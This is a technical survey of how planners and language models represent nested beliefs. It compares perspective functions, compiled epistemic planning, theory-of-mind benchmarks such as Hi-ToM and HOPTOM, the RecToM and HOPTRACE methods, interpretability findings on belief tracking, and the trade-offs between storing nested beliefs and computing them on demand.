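An agent can usually assume that keys are still where it last saw them, but it can't assume this of a moving car. In *Beyond Static Assumptions*, Hu, Li and Xu (2026) describe a thief and a police car that lose sight of each other behind an obstruction. The police know how fast the thief was driving, so they head for where they expect the thief to be. The thief works out what they will expect and accelerates to 200 km/h to be somewhere else.

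Predictive justified perspectives replace the last value seen with a prediction based on all the values the agent has seen. Suppose an agent sees a moving object at position 1, loses sight of it, sees it at position 3 and loses it again. The earlier method would give the positions 1, 1, 3, 3. Predicting steady movement gives 1, 2, 3, 4.

A prediction rule must never change a value that the agent saw, and adding some of the rule's predictions to its input must not change its other predictions. Hu and colleagues prove that beliefs then satisfy the KD45 conditions, and that the time to evaluate a belief grows only polynomially with its depth. They tested the method on a version of Grapevine with changing values, which other epistemic planners couldn't handle.

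### Comparing the planners

Hu and colleagues (2019) compared perspective functions with Muise and colleagues' compiler on two problems, Grapevine and Corridor. In Corridor, agents move along a row of rooms, and anyone in the same room or the next one hears a secret. The goal is for some agents to learn the secret and others not to. The table shows total times for Corridor problems with two goals and Grapevine problems with eight.

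| Problem | Agents | Depth | Facts after compilation | Time with compilation | Time with perspective functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 3 | 1 | 54 | 0.18 s | 0.004 s |
| Corridor | 3 | 3 | 558 | 0.69 s | 0.007 s |
| Corridor | 3 | 5 | 18,702 | 29.5 s | 0.009 s |
| Corridor | 8 | 3 | 8,778 | 15.7 s | 0.009 s |
| Grapevine | 4 | 1 | 96 | 0.46 s | 0.05 s |
| Grapevine | 4 | 3 | 4,704 | 30.7 s | 0.07 s |
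| Grapevine | 8 | 2 | 4,408 | 3 min 48 s | 0.29 s |
| Grapevine | 8 | 3 | Unknown | Out of memory | 0.42 s |

The number of facts in Corridor is exactly the number given by the formula for nested beliefs, plus 40 other facts. With perspective functions, Corridor has 13 facts and the planner makes 48 calls to the outside program at every nesting depth, but each call takes slightly longer as the depth increases.

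Compiling accounts for most of the time in most of these problems, for example 25.7 of the 29.5 seconds. A designer who reused a compiled problem would save that time, but even with compiling time excluded, the compiled version was slower in every problem that both methods finished. The two methods used different search programs, which could explain part of this gap. Hu and colleagues tried using the same program for both, but it was far too slow on the compiled problems.

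Perspective functions can also slow planning. The planner checks every goal in every state it generates, so the number of calls depends on the size of the search. The Grapevine problems with eight agents and eight goals needed 4,528 calls, compared with 48 for those with two goals. Looking up stored facts could be faster on a problem with shallow beliefs and a very long search.

The 2019 comparison was also uneven, because one program handled only knowledge while the other handled false beliefs. The 2023 version fixes this by using justified perspectives to handle false beliefs. Hu and colleagues report that it solved existing benchmarks more efficiently than the compiler, even with a simple prototype planner. Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2024) extended it to common belief and to distributed belief, which combines what the members of a group believe, in *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed,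 Common Belief Can*. They describe the result as the only planning tool that can solve problems involving either.

### What these planners leave out

Perspective functions are fast partly because the modeller writes the rules for who can see what in advance. A mistake in those rules affects beliefs at every order. The rules are often short. Corridor and Grapevine differ only in whether an agent can see into the next room. A rule for whether a distracted person has noticed something is harder to write. Predictive perspectives also need a rule for each way a value can change.

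Both methods leave out some beliefs that contain "or". Suppose Ann knows that Ben has put the key in one of two drawers, but not which. If she opens the left drawer and finds it empty, she should conclude that the key is in the right one. A Kripke model has a world for each drawer and drops one when she looks. Muise and colleagues' list has no entry for "left or right", and a perspective function omits the key's location. Hu and colleagues' program can check a goal that contains "or", but it can't store that kind of belief and reason from it later. Their example is the muddy children puzzle, in which each child has to keep two possibilities in mind until the others' answers rule one out.

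A related problem is recognizing facts that are true whatever the missing value is. Even if Ann has never seen the key, she can be sure that it either is or isn't in the drawer. A program can establish this by trying every combination of values for what she hasn't seen, but the time needed may grow exponentially. Hu and colleagues' method runs in polynomial time and labels each formula true, false or unknown, but it labels this one "unknown".

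Lies are also hard to represent with justified perspectives. An agent observes only true facts about the current state, so any false belief it has about the key must once have been true. Ben can mislead Ann by moving the key without her seeing, but not just by telling her that it is in the drawer. A modeller could add a variable for what Ben said, but would also need a rule to turn his statement into her belief. In the compiled example, the designer wrote Ann's new belief directly into the effects of Ben telling her.

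These planners leave out other people's goals, which is the most important omission for dealing with them. The variables and stored facts mostly describe the physical world, and the nested attitudes are knowledge and beliefs about it. A modeller could add "Ann wants the key" as another fact, and Ben could then believe it, but the planner would not infer from it that she will walk to the drawer. Muise and colleagues assume that the planning agent controls everybody's actions. If Ben wants to keep the key, their planner could therefore return a plan in which Ann goes home, even though she wants the key. To predict whether she would do that, Ben needs a model of how she chooses her actions, such as the planners used in plan recognition or the intentional models in an I-POMDP.

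## Nested beliefs in language models

The planners in the last section need a modeller to specify who can see what. Without such rules, a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can read a story in ordinary language and answer a question such as where Ann thinks Ben thinks the key is. Nobody programmed it to represent viewpoints, so researchers have to study its answers or examine its internal workings to find out whether it does.

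### Early tests and an adult-level score

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Hi-ToM, a test of deeply nested beliefs. In each story, five people enter a room and leave one at a time, and some of them move an object between containers before leaving. In half the stories, people also make false claims about where the object is, and the instructions explain when a listener should believe them. The questions range from where the object really is to where one person thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks it is.

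GPT-4, the strongest model tested, chose the correct container from the list 58% of the time, and 60% when asked to reason step by step. On fourth-order questions, it gave the same answer as on the first-order question about the same story 60% of the time, although the correct answers matched in only 22% of cases. It therefore seems to have often answered an easier question than the one it was asked.

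Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) reported a more favourable result in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. They wrote seven short stories about everyday situations, such as rivalry at work, and asked models and people whether statements about the characters' thoughts and feelings were true. GPT-4 was right 89% of the time and people 90%. At the highest level of nesting, GPT-4 scored 93% and people 82%, but this difference was not statistically significant. The result dates from January 2024, when they tested GPT-4.

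About 29,000 people each judged one statement, and Street and colleagues counted the majority's verdict on each statement as the human answer. The human scores may therefore overstate how accurate a typical person is.

Their levels run from two to six and count the reader, the characters and every verb for a mental state, even when the verbs are in separate clauses. You and colleagues later checked the statements and reported that those at the two highest levels contain chains of only three or four attitudes. In about half of the true statements with chains this long, the story gives the nested attitude outright, so a reader can find the answer in a single sentence.

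### Effective order

You et al. argue that the number of names in a question is a poor measure of how much nesting it tests. They propose a measure called effective order, which depends on the story as well as the question. To compute it, they work through the question's layers from the outside in, find the latest event that settles each layer, and count the distinct events.

In the earlier example of four people and a cake, the question is "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" Suppose Amy puts the cake on the table, then moves it to the cupboard, the fridge and finally the oven. In one version of the story, all four people stay in the room and see each other watching. In another, Dan leaves after the cake goes on the table, Carol after it goes in the cupboard, and Ben after it goes in the fridge. Everyone still in the room sees each of them leave.

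| Layer of the question | If everyone stays | If they leave one by one |
|---|---|---|
| Where does Amy think the cake is? | Oven (fourth event) | Oven (fourth event) |
| Where does Amy think Ben thinks it is? | Oven (fourth event) | Fridge (third event) |
| Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks it is? | Oven (fourth event) | Cupboard (second event) |
| Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks it is? | Oven (fourth event) | Table (first event) |

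The question is fourth-order in both versions, but its effective order is one if everyone stays and four if they leave one by one. A question's effective order equals its number of layers when each layer depends on a different event.

By this measure, the story about the key is fairly easy. Only two events change where the key is, so a question about its location has an effective order of at most two, however many times "thinks" appears in it. For example, Ann's third-order belief that Ben believes she thinks the key is in the drawer has an effective order of two.

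You et al. calculated the effective order of the deepest questions in three existing tests. Hi-ToM, ToMi and ExploreToM all consist mainly of stories about people who miss some of the events.

| Test | Order of the questions | Mean effective order | Share with full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

Only three of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions have full effective order, meaning that every layer adds something. In just over half of the cases where a layer adds nothing, the extra person saw the same event as somebody already in the chain. In a third of the cases, the people saw different things, but nobody moved the object in between. In the rest, a single remark settles several layers at once. Shortcuts also work for 85% of the fourth-order questions, because the right answer is also the object's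 real location or the answer to a shorter version of the question.

A question with a low effective order can still be hard, since the reader has to notice that everybody saw the same thing, and GPT-4 did badly on Hi-ToM in 2023. But a high score on such questions is weak evidence of deep reasoning. You et al. say that effective order doesn't measure the least work a reader could do.

### What happens at full effective order

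You and colleagues built their own test, HOPTOM, by deciding who would learn what, and when, before writing each story. The stories include secret observation, deception, late arrivals and people who misread what they see. Each story has five questions with full effective order, one at each order from first to fifth, and four control questions with some kind of shortcut. Models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

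The table shows the percentage of questions with full effective order that models answered correctly. In these runs, the models answered without extended thinking, though many of them are capable of it.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
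| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Mean of the four models | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| People, without rereading | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

The fall from 73.5% to 20.0% is for models that had to answer immediately. With extended thinking, their mean accuracy was 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth.

The answer format can matter even more. When You and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 seven options to choose from, its accuracy on questions with full effective order rose from 35% to 89%. GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly changed on these questions, and Gemini 3 Flash gained 11 points. Options can help a model eliminate wrong answers, but elimination seems unlikely to explain a gain of 54 points. The wrong options could include the real location and the answers to shorter questions, and a random guess would be right only 14% of the time. Claude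 can therefore probably work out more than its written answers show.

The last row of the table comes from a pilot study with 20 people, who read three stories and answered nine questions about each. They could not reread a story while answering, whereas the models had the whole text available. Their low scores therefore partly reflect the limits of memory and don't show that the models reason better than people. Still, under the same conditions, the participants got 42% of the fourth-order controls right, compared with 7% of the questions with full effective order, so the shortcuts evidently helped. In earlier experiments by Wilson and colleagues, people who could reread the story also did badly without the shortcuts.

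### RecToM: one perspective inside another

RecToM is the method that Lei and colleagues checked against the KD45 conditions. It closely resembles the justified perspectives used in planning, except that a language model interprets the story and judges what each character observes. It works as follows:

1. The model turns each sentence into a list of facts that become true or stop being true. It separates lasting changes, such as a key moving, from passing events, such as somebody making a claim.
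2. A program adds up the lasting changes to get the state of the world after each sentence.
3. The model picks out the names in the question, from the outermost to the innermost.
4. For the first name, the model marks which states and events that character could observe. Where the character can't see the state, the method carries forward what the character last believed and changes it only in response to events the character did observe.
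5. The result replaces the true history, and the method repeats the fourth step inside it for the next name.
6. After the last name, the model answers a simple question, such as "Where is the key?", from the final state.

Lei and colleagues tested RecToM on 400 Hi-ToM questions. It answered every question correctly with GPT-5.4 and with Qwen3.5, a smaller open model, while the best of the other methods they tried scored about 90% with each of these two models. RecToM scored 98.5% with Gemini 3 Flash and 99.5% with Gemma 4. On FANToM, where people join and leave a conversation, it scored 97.5% with GPT-5.4 and 86% with Gemma 4.

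Keeping explicit states matters more than whether the program or the language model updates them. When Lei and colleagues had the language model, rather than the program, update the states, accuracy on Hi-ToM fell by at most 1.5 points. When they kept only a list of the events each character had observed, accuracy fell by 4 to 11 points.

Most of the remaining mistakes were misreadings of the text. In one story, Leonardo notices that a tree has sturdy branches. A branch then snaps, and the story says that he doesn't notice. The model still marked the event as something he had observed, so his perspective included the broken branch and the answer was wrong. In FANToM, the model sometimes treated a person who heard the end of a conversation as having heard all of it.

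On Hi-ToM, RecToM used about 6,600 tokens (words or parts of words) per question with GPT-5.4, compared with 600 for a prompt that asks the model to reason step by step.

### HOPTRACE: one set of records for every question

RecToM starts again for each new chain of names. HOPTRACE, which You and colleagues propose, reads the story once and stores records that can answer any number of questions. Each record contains the new value (such as the key's location), the people whose own belief changes to that value, and a description of who knows which others have the information. For the key story with the window, two records are enough.

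| Record | Location | Who has the information | Whose own belief changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drawer | Ann and Ben together | Ann and Ben |
| 2 | Shelf | Ann → Ben | Ann and Ben |

"Together" means that Ann and Ben have common knowledge that they both have the information. The arrow means that Ann watched Ben get the information without Ben knowing she was watching. To see whether a record covers a chain of names, the program starts in the first group and follows the names in order. Each name must be in the same group as the one before it or in the group the arrow leads to. For a single name, the program only checks whose own belief changed.

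To find where Ann thinks Ben thinks she thinks the key is, an ordinary program searches the records three times, each time from the latest to the earliest:

1. For "Ann", it stops at record 2, because her own belief changed to the shelf.
2. For "Ann, Ben", it also stops at record 2, because the arrow leads from Ann to Ben.
3. For "Ann, Ben, Ann", record 2 fails, because no arrow leads back from Ben to Ann. Record 1 covers the chain, so the answer is "in the drawer".

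The final answer depends only on the last search, and the others provide a trace that a person can check. Each search must start again from the end of the story. If a program instead looked up Ann's own latest belief, then Ben's own belief at that time, and then Ann's again, it would stay at record 2 throughout and wrongly answer "on the shelf". When You and colleagues replaced the separate searches with a similar shortcut, accuracy fell by 40 points.

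They compared the methods on the prose versions of their stories, using the 500 questions with full effective order. The table shows the mean accuracy for the same four models, without extended thinking.

| Method | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| RecToM | 74.5 | 64.8 | 49.0 | 45.0 | 41.3 |
| HOPTRACE | 91.8 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 81.0 |

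HOPTRACE used an average of 4,235 tokens and one call to the language model per story, and answered all nine questions from the result. RecToM used 164,641 tokens and about 32 calls to answer five of them. Extended thinking raised HOPTRACE's accuracy to 83% at fourth order and 86% at fifth.

Oddly, HOPTRACE does better on fifth-order questions than on second-order ones. The design of the test may partly explain this, because the innermost layer of a fifth-order question usually goes back to one of the earliest events in the story. If the language model leaves an arrow out of a record, the search skips that record and continues to an earlier one, which is more likely to be right for a fifth-order question than for a second-order one.

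Errors come mainly from incorrect records. Accuracy on 90 of the questions rose from 73% to 100% when You and colleagues supplied correct ones. Qwen3-32B, an open model that often left out one-sided or mistaken observations, reached only 39% on the whole test with HOPTRACE, compared with 68% for Gemma 4 31B.

In both methods, therefore, the language model mainly reads the story, while explicit rules do most of the nesting. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) argues that tests should separate keeping track of events from inferring beliefs, since a model can fail at either. A high score for HOPTRACE is evidence that a model can describe who observed what, but it is little evidence about whether the model can work out nested beliefs by itself.

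### Why RecToM scored 100% in one paper and 72% in another

You et al. also tested RecToM on Hi-ToM and report scores between 61% and 80%, with a mean of 72%. RecToM's own paper reports between 98.5% and 100%. Most of the models differed between the two papers, but those You et al. used were generally newer, so weaker models are unlikely to explain the lower scores. Both papers used Gemini 3 Flash, which allows a closer comparison. Both also include TimeToM, a method that tracks each character's beliefs along a timeline.

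| Method, with Gemini 3 Flash | Lei and colleagues | You and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | 92.3% | 70.6% |
| TimeToM | 87.8% | 45.6% |
| RecToM | 98.5% | 67.5% |

RecToM's score fell by 31 points, but the score for asking the model to reason step by step also fell, by 22 points, so the drop was not unique to RecToM. Several differences could explain it.

The first is that Lei and colleagues left Gemini at its default setting, which allows a lot of reasoning before each answer, while the main runs in the HOPTRACE paper didn't request extended thinking. RecToM makes many separate judgements, and a mistake about what one character observed carries over into every perspective nested inside that character's. However, when Lei and colleagues reduced Gemini's reasoning effort to low, RecToM still scored 97%. Turning thinking off might have a larger effect, but they didn't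 test this.

The prompts also differed. Lei and colleagues' prompts for Hi-ToM include rules specific to that test, such as that everyone can tell when someone enters or leaves a room, and that only the speaker and listener hear a private remark. You and colleagues adapted the prompts for their comparison, and a small change to such a rule could produce wrong perspectives in many stories. The adapted version also used about 33,000 tokens per question on HOPTOM, several times what Lei and colleagues report for Hi-ToM, though this may be partly because HOPTOM's stories are different.

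Hi-ToM's answer key may be another reason. Each of its 600 questions appears twice, in two prompt styles, and You and colleagues found that for 138 of them, the two copies have different "correct" answers. If a test marks the same answer against both copies, no method can score above 88.5%. HOPTRACE's best score on Hi-ToM was 87.6%, so it may have been close to the limit.

The conflicts affect 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions. Lei and colleagues used 80 fourth-order questions. If these were all different, at least 15 had conflicting answers, and the perfect score depends on which copy they used. The score still shows that RecToM can follow Hi-ToM's rules almost without error, but Hi-ToM has too few questions with full effective order to show how well the method handles deep nesting.

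### How a model looks up a belief

Scores don't show how a language model arrives at an answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, examined the internal calculations of three open models on very simple stories. In one, Bob fills a container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. The model then has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person couldn't know.

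A language model represents each word of the story as a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers. A mechanism called attention copies information from earlier words to later ones. Prakash and colleagues found a pattern they call a lookback. The model puts one copy of a label next to a piece of information in the story and another at a later word, where it will need that information. Attention then matches the two copies and fetches the information.

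The model uses two lookbacks to answer a question about Carla:

1. It has labelled the people, containers and drinks by the order in which they appear. At the word "coffee", it has stored the labels for "second person" and "second container" together with the one for "second drink". When the question mentions Carla and her container, the model matches their labels and retrieves "second drink".
2. It then uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee".

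To test this, they took the activations at the last word before the answer in another story and put them in the same place in the original. The other story had new drinks and reversed the order of the characters, and its answer was its first drink, tea. In Llama-3-70B, swapping the activations in a late layer changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", as expected. Swapping them in a middle layer changed it to "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but not the right answer to either story. The swap had evidently carried over the label "first drink", which the model then applied to the original story. This is strong evidence that the middle layers contain a label and not yet the word itself.

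If the story adds that Carla can see what Bob does, the model appears to use a third lookback. It labels the sentence about who can see whom, then uses the label to bring information about Bob into its answer about Carla. Prakash and colleagues are less sure exactly what this lookback retrieves, because stories with only two characters can't distinguish the possibilities.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) builds on this work and separates the part of the mechanism that holds the value from the part that selects between what a character believes and what is true. *Mechanist* (2026) reports that during training, small open models develop attention components that help them distinguish facts about the world from people's beliefs.

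The lookback experiments used only first-order questions, and only cases that the model had answered correctly. For higher-order questions, the best evidence comes from You and colleagues, who studied Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. They blocked each model's attention to one paragraph of the story at a time and measured how much less likely its original answer became.

When the model answered correctly, its answer depended heavily on the paragraph that settled the full question and hardly at all on those that settled the shorter questions. When it gave the answer to a shorter question instead, the paragraph that settled that shorter question usually had the most effect, and the one that settled the full question had almost none. Such answers made up 75% of Gemma's mistakes at fourth order and half of Qwen's. GPT-4's answers in 2023 followed a similar pattern.

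In a third-order question, You and colleagues also swapped one name and traced where the information went. It mostly moved directly from the name to the place where the model produces its answer, not through the other names in the chain. This suggests that these models may not construct one viewpoint inside another the way RecToM does, although You and colleagues say the experiment doesn't rule out that they do.

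### BeliefNest: a simulated world for each viewpoint

A robot or game character also has to decide what to do, and it can learn who sees what from its surroundings instead of from a written story. *BeliefNest* (Sagara, Terao and Iwahashi, 2025) represents each viewpoint as a separate world in the video game Minecraft. One world contains what is really happening, another contains what an agent believes, and a world nested inside that one contains what the agent thinks somebody else believes. A program can add or remove these worlds as needed.

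Normally, when a world changes, the program works out what an agent can see from its position, updates those parts of the nested world that represents the agent's beliefs, and leaves the rest unchanged. The agent can also disconnect a nested world from the one above it and try out a plan there without affecting reality. For example, it can put a copy of another person in the nested world that represents that person's beliefs, and use a language model to predict what the copy would do.

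Sagara and colleagues tried this on three versions of the Sally-Anne task, with an observer in the room and GPT-4o choosing Sally's action. In one version, Sally moves to a spot from which she can see Anne move a diamond to another box, but the observer can't see where Sally has gone. This closely resembles Ben's position in the key story with the window. In the observer's model of Sally, the diamond was still in the old box, and the program predicted that she would look there. This is correct because the observer couldn't know that she had seen the move. BeliefNest also gave the right answer in a test that required working out the observer's belief about John's belief about Mary's belief.

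These are demonstrations on a few scenes, and Sagara and colleagues didn't compare them with what GPT-4o would have predicted from a description of the same events. The approach is attractive because the positions of walls and people determine who sees what, so nobody has to write a rule for each scene. But every viewpoint needs a whole simulated world. With three agents, representing every viewpoint to a depth of three would take 39 worlds besides the real one, so it's important to add them only when needed.

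### Goals and intentions

Most of these tests are about where somebody thinks an object is. HOPTRACE's records cover only beliefs about specified facts, and the part of BigToM (a test with more natural stories) that Lei and colleagues used covers only beliefs. In BeliefNest, the researchers gave the simulated Sally the goal of getting a diamond, so the program had to predict her action but not work out what she wanted.

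The statements by Street and colleagues include desires, intentions and emotions, but the researchers didn't control for the type of attitude, so the scores can't show whether models handle goals better or worse than beliefs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes another test that covers intentions and desires as well as beliefs, at first and second order. Even strong models did worse than people on it, particularly when somebody had a false belief. The survey also distinguishes predicting another agent's behaviour from adapting one's own behaviour to that prediction, and says that tests have neglected adaptation.

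*Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) describes an experiment in which three language-model agents delivered food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city. In some runs, each agent first wrote down what it expected the others to do. Stronger models sometimes coordinated better as a result, but weaker ones often predicted wrongly and then got in each other's way. GPT-4o did well with or without the predictions. All the models were from 2024 or earlier. The main measure was the health of the districts, which doesn't show how often an agent was right about another's intentions.

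Effective order would also be harder to calculate for goals. A story usually states where the key went and who was watching, so a researcher can identify the event that settles each belief. But it may never state that Ben wants Ann to look in the drawer, G(Ben, B(Ann, drawer)). A reader has to infer this goal from all of Ben's behaviour, and careful readers could disagree about which event settled it.

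## Storing nested attitudes or building them on demand

Most of the systems described so far store some nested attitudes in advance and build others when needed. To make the drawbacks of each method easier to see, we first compare a program that stores every nested attitude with one that stores only those it cannot derive.

| | Precomputed nesting | On-demand nesting |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | An entry for every chain of attitudes and every fact, up to a fixed depth | The program's own beliefs, known exceptions and a history of who saw what |
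| Cost of an event | Finding and changing every entry it affects | Adding it to the history |
| Cost of a query | One lookup | Building each layer of the chain |
| Likely errors | Entries that an update missed, and no answer beyond the depth limit | Gaps in the history, and conflicts that nothing has asked about |

### How many entries there are

Suppose a program stores the beliefs of five agents up to fourth order. It can skip chains that name the same agent twice in a row, since "Ann believes that Ann believes" adds nothing. That leaves five choices for the first name and four for each later one:

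5 + 20 + 80 + 320 = 425

If each step can be a belief, a goal or an intention, there are three times as many chains at first order, nine times as many at second, and so on:

15 + 180 + 2,160 + 25,920 = 28,275

Every chain needs an entry for every fact, so with 1,000 facts the program needs 425,000 entries for beliefs alone and 28,275,000 for all three types.

The larger count is a lower bound, because the program can safely skip repeated names only after "believes". Ann can want to believe that the key is in the drawer without believing it, so G(Ann, B(Ann, drawer)) needs its own entry. If the program leaves out only agents' beliefs about their own attitudes, the total rises to 44,325 chains. If it must also represent people like Frank, who may not know what he resents, it needs all 54,240. Each entry must also record whether Ann believes something, believes the opposite or has no opinion.

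A program that is one of the five agents needs only the chains that start with its own name, a fifth of the total. The key story has two agents, so all the agents' beliefs about the key's location up to fourth order fit in eight entries.

Updating the right entries is now a bigger problem than storing them all, since even 28 million would take up only a few megabytes of memory. If all five agents openly watch the key move, all 425 belief entries about its location change. If only Ann and Ben watch it together, and the other three suspect nothing, the program has to find and change only the eight entries whose chains name nobody but Ann and Ben.

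Whether this work saves computation overall depends on how many questions the program must answer per event. Suppose that changing an entry, looking one up and recording an event each take one unit of computation, and that building a nested belief takes five units per layer. For an event that everybody watches, the full store takes less computation than building on demand only if at least 23 fourth-order questions come before the next event. A store that stops at second order has only 25 entries to change, so it takes less after three second-order questions. These figures are invented, but they show why a shallow store can be worth keeping when a deep one isn't.

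Storing nested attitudes suits a planner poorly, because every action it tries creates a new state that it may query only a few times. This is consistent with the tests in which perspective functions outperformed a compiled list of nested beliefs.

### The Gorbachev argument

Ballim and colleagues ask readers whether they already know what Gorbachev believes the US President believes about Colonel Qaddafi, adapting a question Wilks and Bien asked about Reagan and Begin. The answer is probably no, and they take this as support for building nested beliefs only when a program needs them. They call this more plausible, both psychologically and computationally, than storing them in advance.

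The example is reasonable evidence about people, but it rather favours the view that they build nested beliefs on demand, because few readers have ever had a reason to consider Gorbachev's view of the President's view. A man asked what his wife thinks he thinks of her mother may answer at once, because the subject has come up before. He might have remembered the answer or worked it out very quickly, and he probably couldn't tell which. The thought experiment is therefore good evidence that people don't store every nested belief in advance, but it doesn't show whether they store the ones they use often.

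It provides no evidence about which approach is more efficient for a program. Ballim and colleagues themselves recommend storage for a similar problem later in the same paper. A system that receives "Can you give me your departure time?" could work out each time that this is a request rather than a question about ability. They consider this inefficient and would have the system learn the interpretation and store it whole, since such interpretations change little over time. The same reasoning applies to nested beliefs. A program might sensibly store Ann's opinion of Ben's honesty, which it may use every day, but wait until somebody asks before working out where Ann thinks Ben believes a key is.

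### Predicting what a plan will need

Lee and Wilks point out that a program can't determine which beliefs a plan will need until it is building the plan. This is a strong argument against storing a selection of nested beliefs, but it doesn't apply to a program that stores all of them up to some depth. Such a store might still be too large, but its size depends heavily on depth, and Lee and Wilks also report that recorded dialogues needed no more than two levels of nesting. For five agents, two orders of belief come to 25 chains, or 195 with goals and intentions. If Lee and Wilks's two levels don't include the speaker's own attitude, a third order is needed, and the numbers rise to 105 and 2,355. A complete store of this depth therefore looks quite practical.

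A designer can't limit the number of facts so easily. In the Map Task, the maps determine from the start which facts are relevant. Lee and Wilks's argument is strongest for open conversation, where John might bring up his car, his appendix or the shape of the Earth.

Building beliefs during planning makes the search longer, because ViewGen must plan another ascription for every belief missing from Ann's viewpoint. If it discards the result, it has to do the same work for the next plan.

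### Where on-demand nesting goes wrong

A program can build a nested belief later only if it has kept the evidence for it, and ViewGen's way of saving space loses that evidence when Ben moves the key. But no program can keep a record of every event forever. It can safely discard old records of the key's location after everybody has openly watched it move, since every chain of beliefs about its present location is then based on that event. But Ben may still need the old records if he later discovers that somebody lied to him about where the key had been.

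Reasoning about nested beliefs can take too long to be useful. *Stochastic Dynamic Games in Belief Space* (2019) limits its robots to first-order beliefs, because higher orders quickly become intractable and the algorithm has to run in real time. It assumes that each robot's belief about another is the same as the other's belief about itself, so a robot can't represent another robot being mistaken about it. Language models can answer questions about deeper nesting, but not always quickly. In You and colleagues' tests, the two methods that work through a story's perspectives recursively took between 268 and 1,258 seconds per story, depending on the model. That is acceptable for a benchmark but too slow for a robot deciding whether to step aside for somebody.

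Views built at different times can also be inconsistent. A language model might read the key story to answer one question and infer that Ann could see the shelf through the window, then reread it for another question and infer that she couldn't. Each answer might be reasonable, but a plan that relies on both may fail. The same thing can happen without any misreading if Ben builds Ann's view of the drawer, learns something about her, and then builds her view of the shelf.

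The most serious problem is that a conflict can go unnoticed until a query depends on it. After moving the key, Ben finds Ann's umbrella under the window, where it wasn't when she left. His program records the umbrella, but it doesn't build Ann's viewpoint or consider what the umbrella implies about it, because there has been no query about what she believes about the key. Ben goes home and leaves the key on the shelf. When he wonders the next morning where Ann will look, the program infers that she probably watched him move the key, but by then the key has gone.

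A program that stored B(Ben, B(Ann, drawer)) and checked it against each new piece of evidence could have warned Ben in time. Storing the belief without rechecking it would not have helped, and the program would also have needed a rule connecting the umbrella with somebody standing at the window. Ben's plan depends on Ann believing that the key is in the drawer, so his program could recheck just that belief after every event and leave the other nested beliefs until they come up.

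### Keeping an answer with its grounds

A program can build a nested belief when it is first asked for and cache it for later queries. This is safe only if the program can tell when the belief has gone out of date. Percolation keeps some results of earlier reasoning but doesn't record where they came from. A better cache would store B(Ben, B(Ann, drawer)) along with its grounds, which are that Ann put the key in the drawer and that she hasn't seen it since. If Ben notices her at the window while he moves the key, the second ground fails, and the program discards the belief or works it out again.

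Grounds of the form "she hasn't seen it since" are awkward because many different events could defeat them. The program has to check each new event against them, so the cache brings back some of the updating that on-demand nesting was supposed to avoid, but only for answers that have been requested.

Taylor's belief model for the Map Task also records grounds, but it derives beliefs as soon as something relevant happens instead of waiting for a question. It keeps general rules separately and applies them only to landmarks and route sections that have come up. When Doris says that the first part of the route goes left of the palm beach, the model of Fred creates entries for five propositions:

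- that she said it
- that the description is true
- that the palm beach is on the map
- that the agent can place the palm beach
- that the agent can place that part of the route

Each proposition gets an entry at all three of the model's levels, so one remark produces fifteen entries, some of which start without support. Answering a query then requires only checking the labels that record what each entry depends on.

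To make this work, Taylor doesn't let designers write rules that arbitrarily link one agent's belief to another's, such as "if Ann believes the key is valuable, Ben believes she will look for it." Taylor also assumes that no agent has a goal that requires misleading a partner.

### A shallow store that can be extended

Carletta's 1991 state-based representation relies on the fact that moves in a dialogue change beliefs in predictable ways. If one person asks, "Do you have the swamp?" and the other says yes, a program can directly record that they now both know about it, without proving this from general axioms. Carletta argues that running a theorem prover after every utterance is slower than necessary, and connects the simple representation to a more complete one for cases that need complex reasoning.

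The simple representation gives up some accuracy. *Risk-Taking and Recovery in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Carletta, 1992) describes a model of belief that risks missing part of a dialogue's meaning in return for efficiency. The justification is that people also try to finish tasks with as little effort as possible, and have strategies for recovering when a risky shortcut fails. This trade-off works well when a mistake only leads to one more question, but less well when the partner is happy to let the mistake continue.

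It is also hard for a program to detect when it should switch to the fuller representation, because the shallow one lacks the distinctions that would show something was missing. Taylor and Carletta's simulation extrapolates beliefs below its depth limit, so it always produces an answer, even when the actual deeper beliefs are different. A practical signal might be an action that the shallow model can't explain, such as Ann rummaging in the drawer after Ben has secretly noticed her at the window.

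Researchers still use shallow stores. *SpatialToM* (2026) has a model maintain a memory of what one agent knows and what that agent thinks another believes, and revise it as new visual evidence arrives. The model is told to update the other agent's recorded belief only if there is evidence that the other agent perceived or learned of a change, and otherwise to keep the older belief. This rule addresses the mistake that ViewGen's storage scheme makes when Ben moves the key. The version that stores its memory as a graph labels each belief with one of two holders. It can represent Ben's belief about Ann's belief, but it has no separate label for Ann's belief about that belief.

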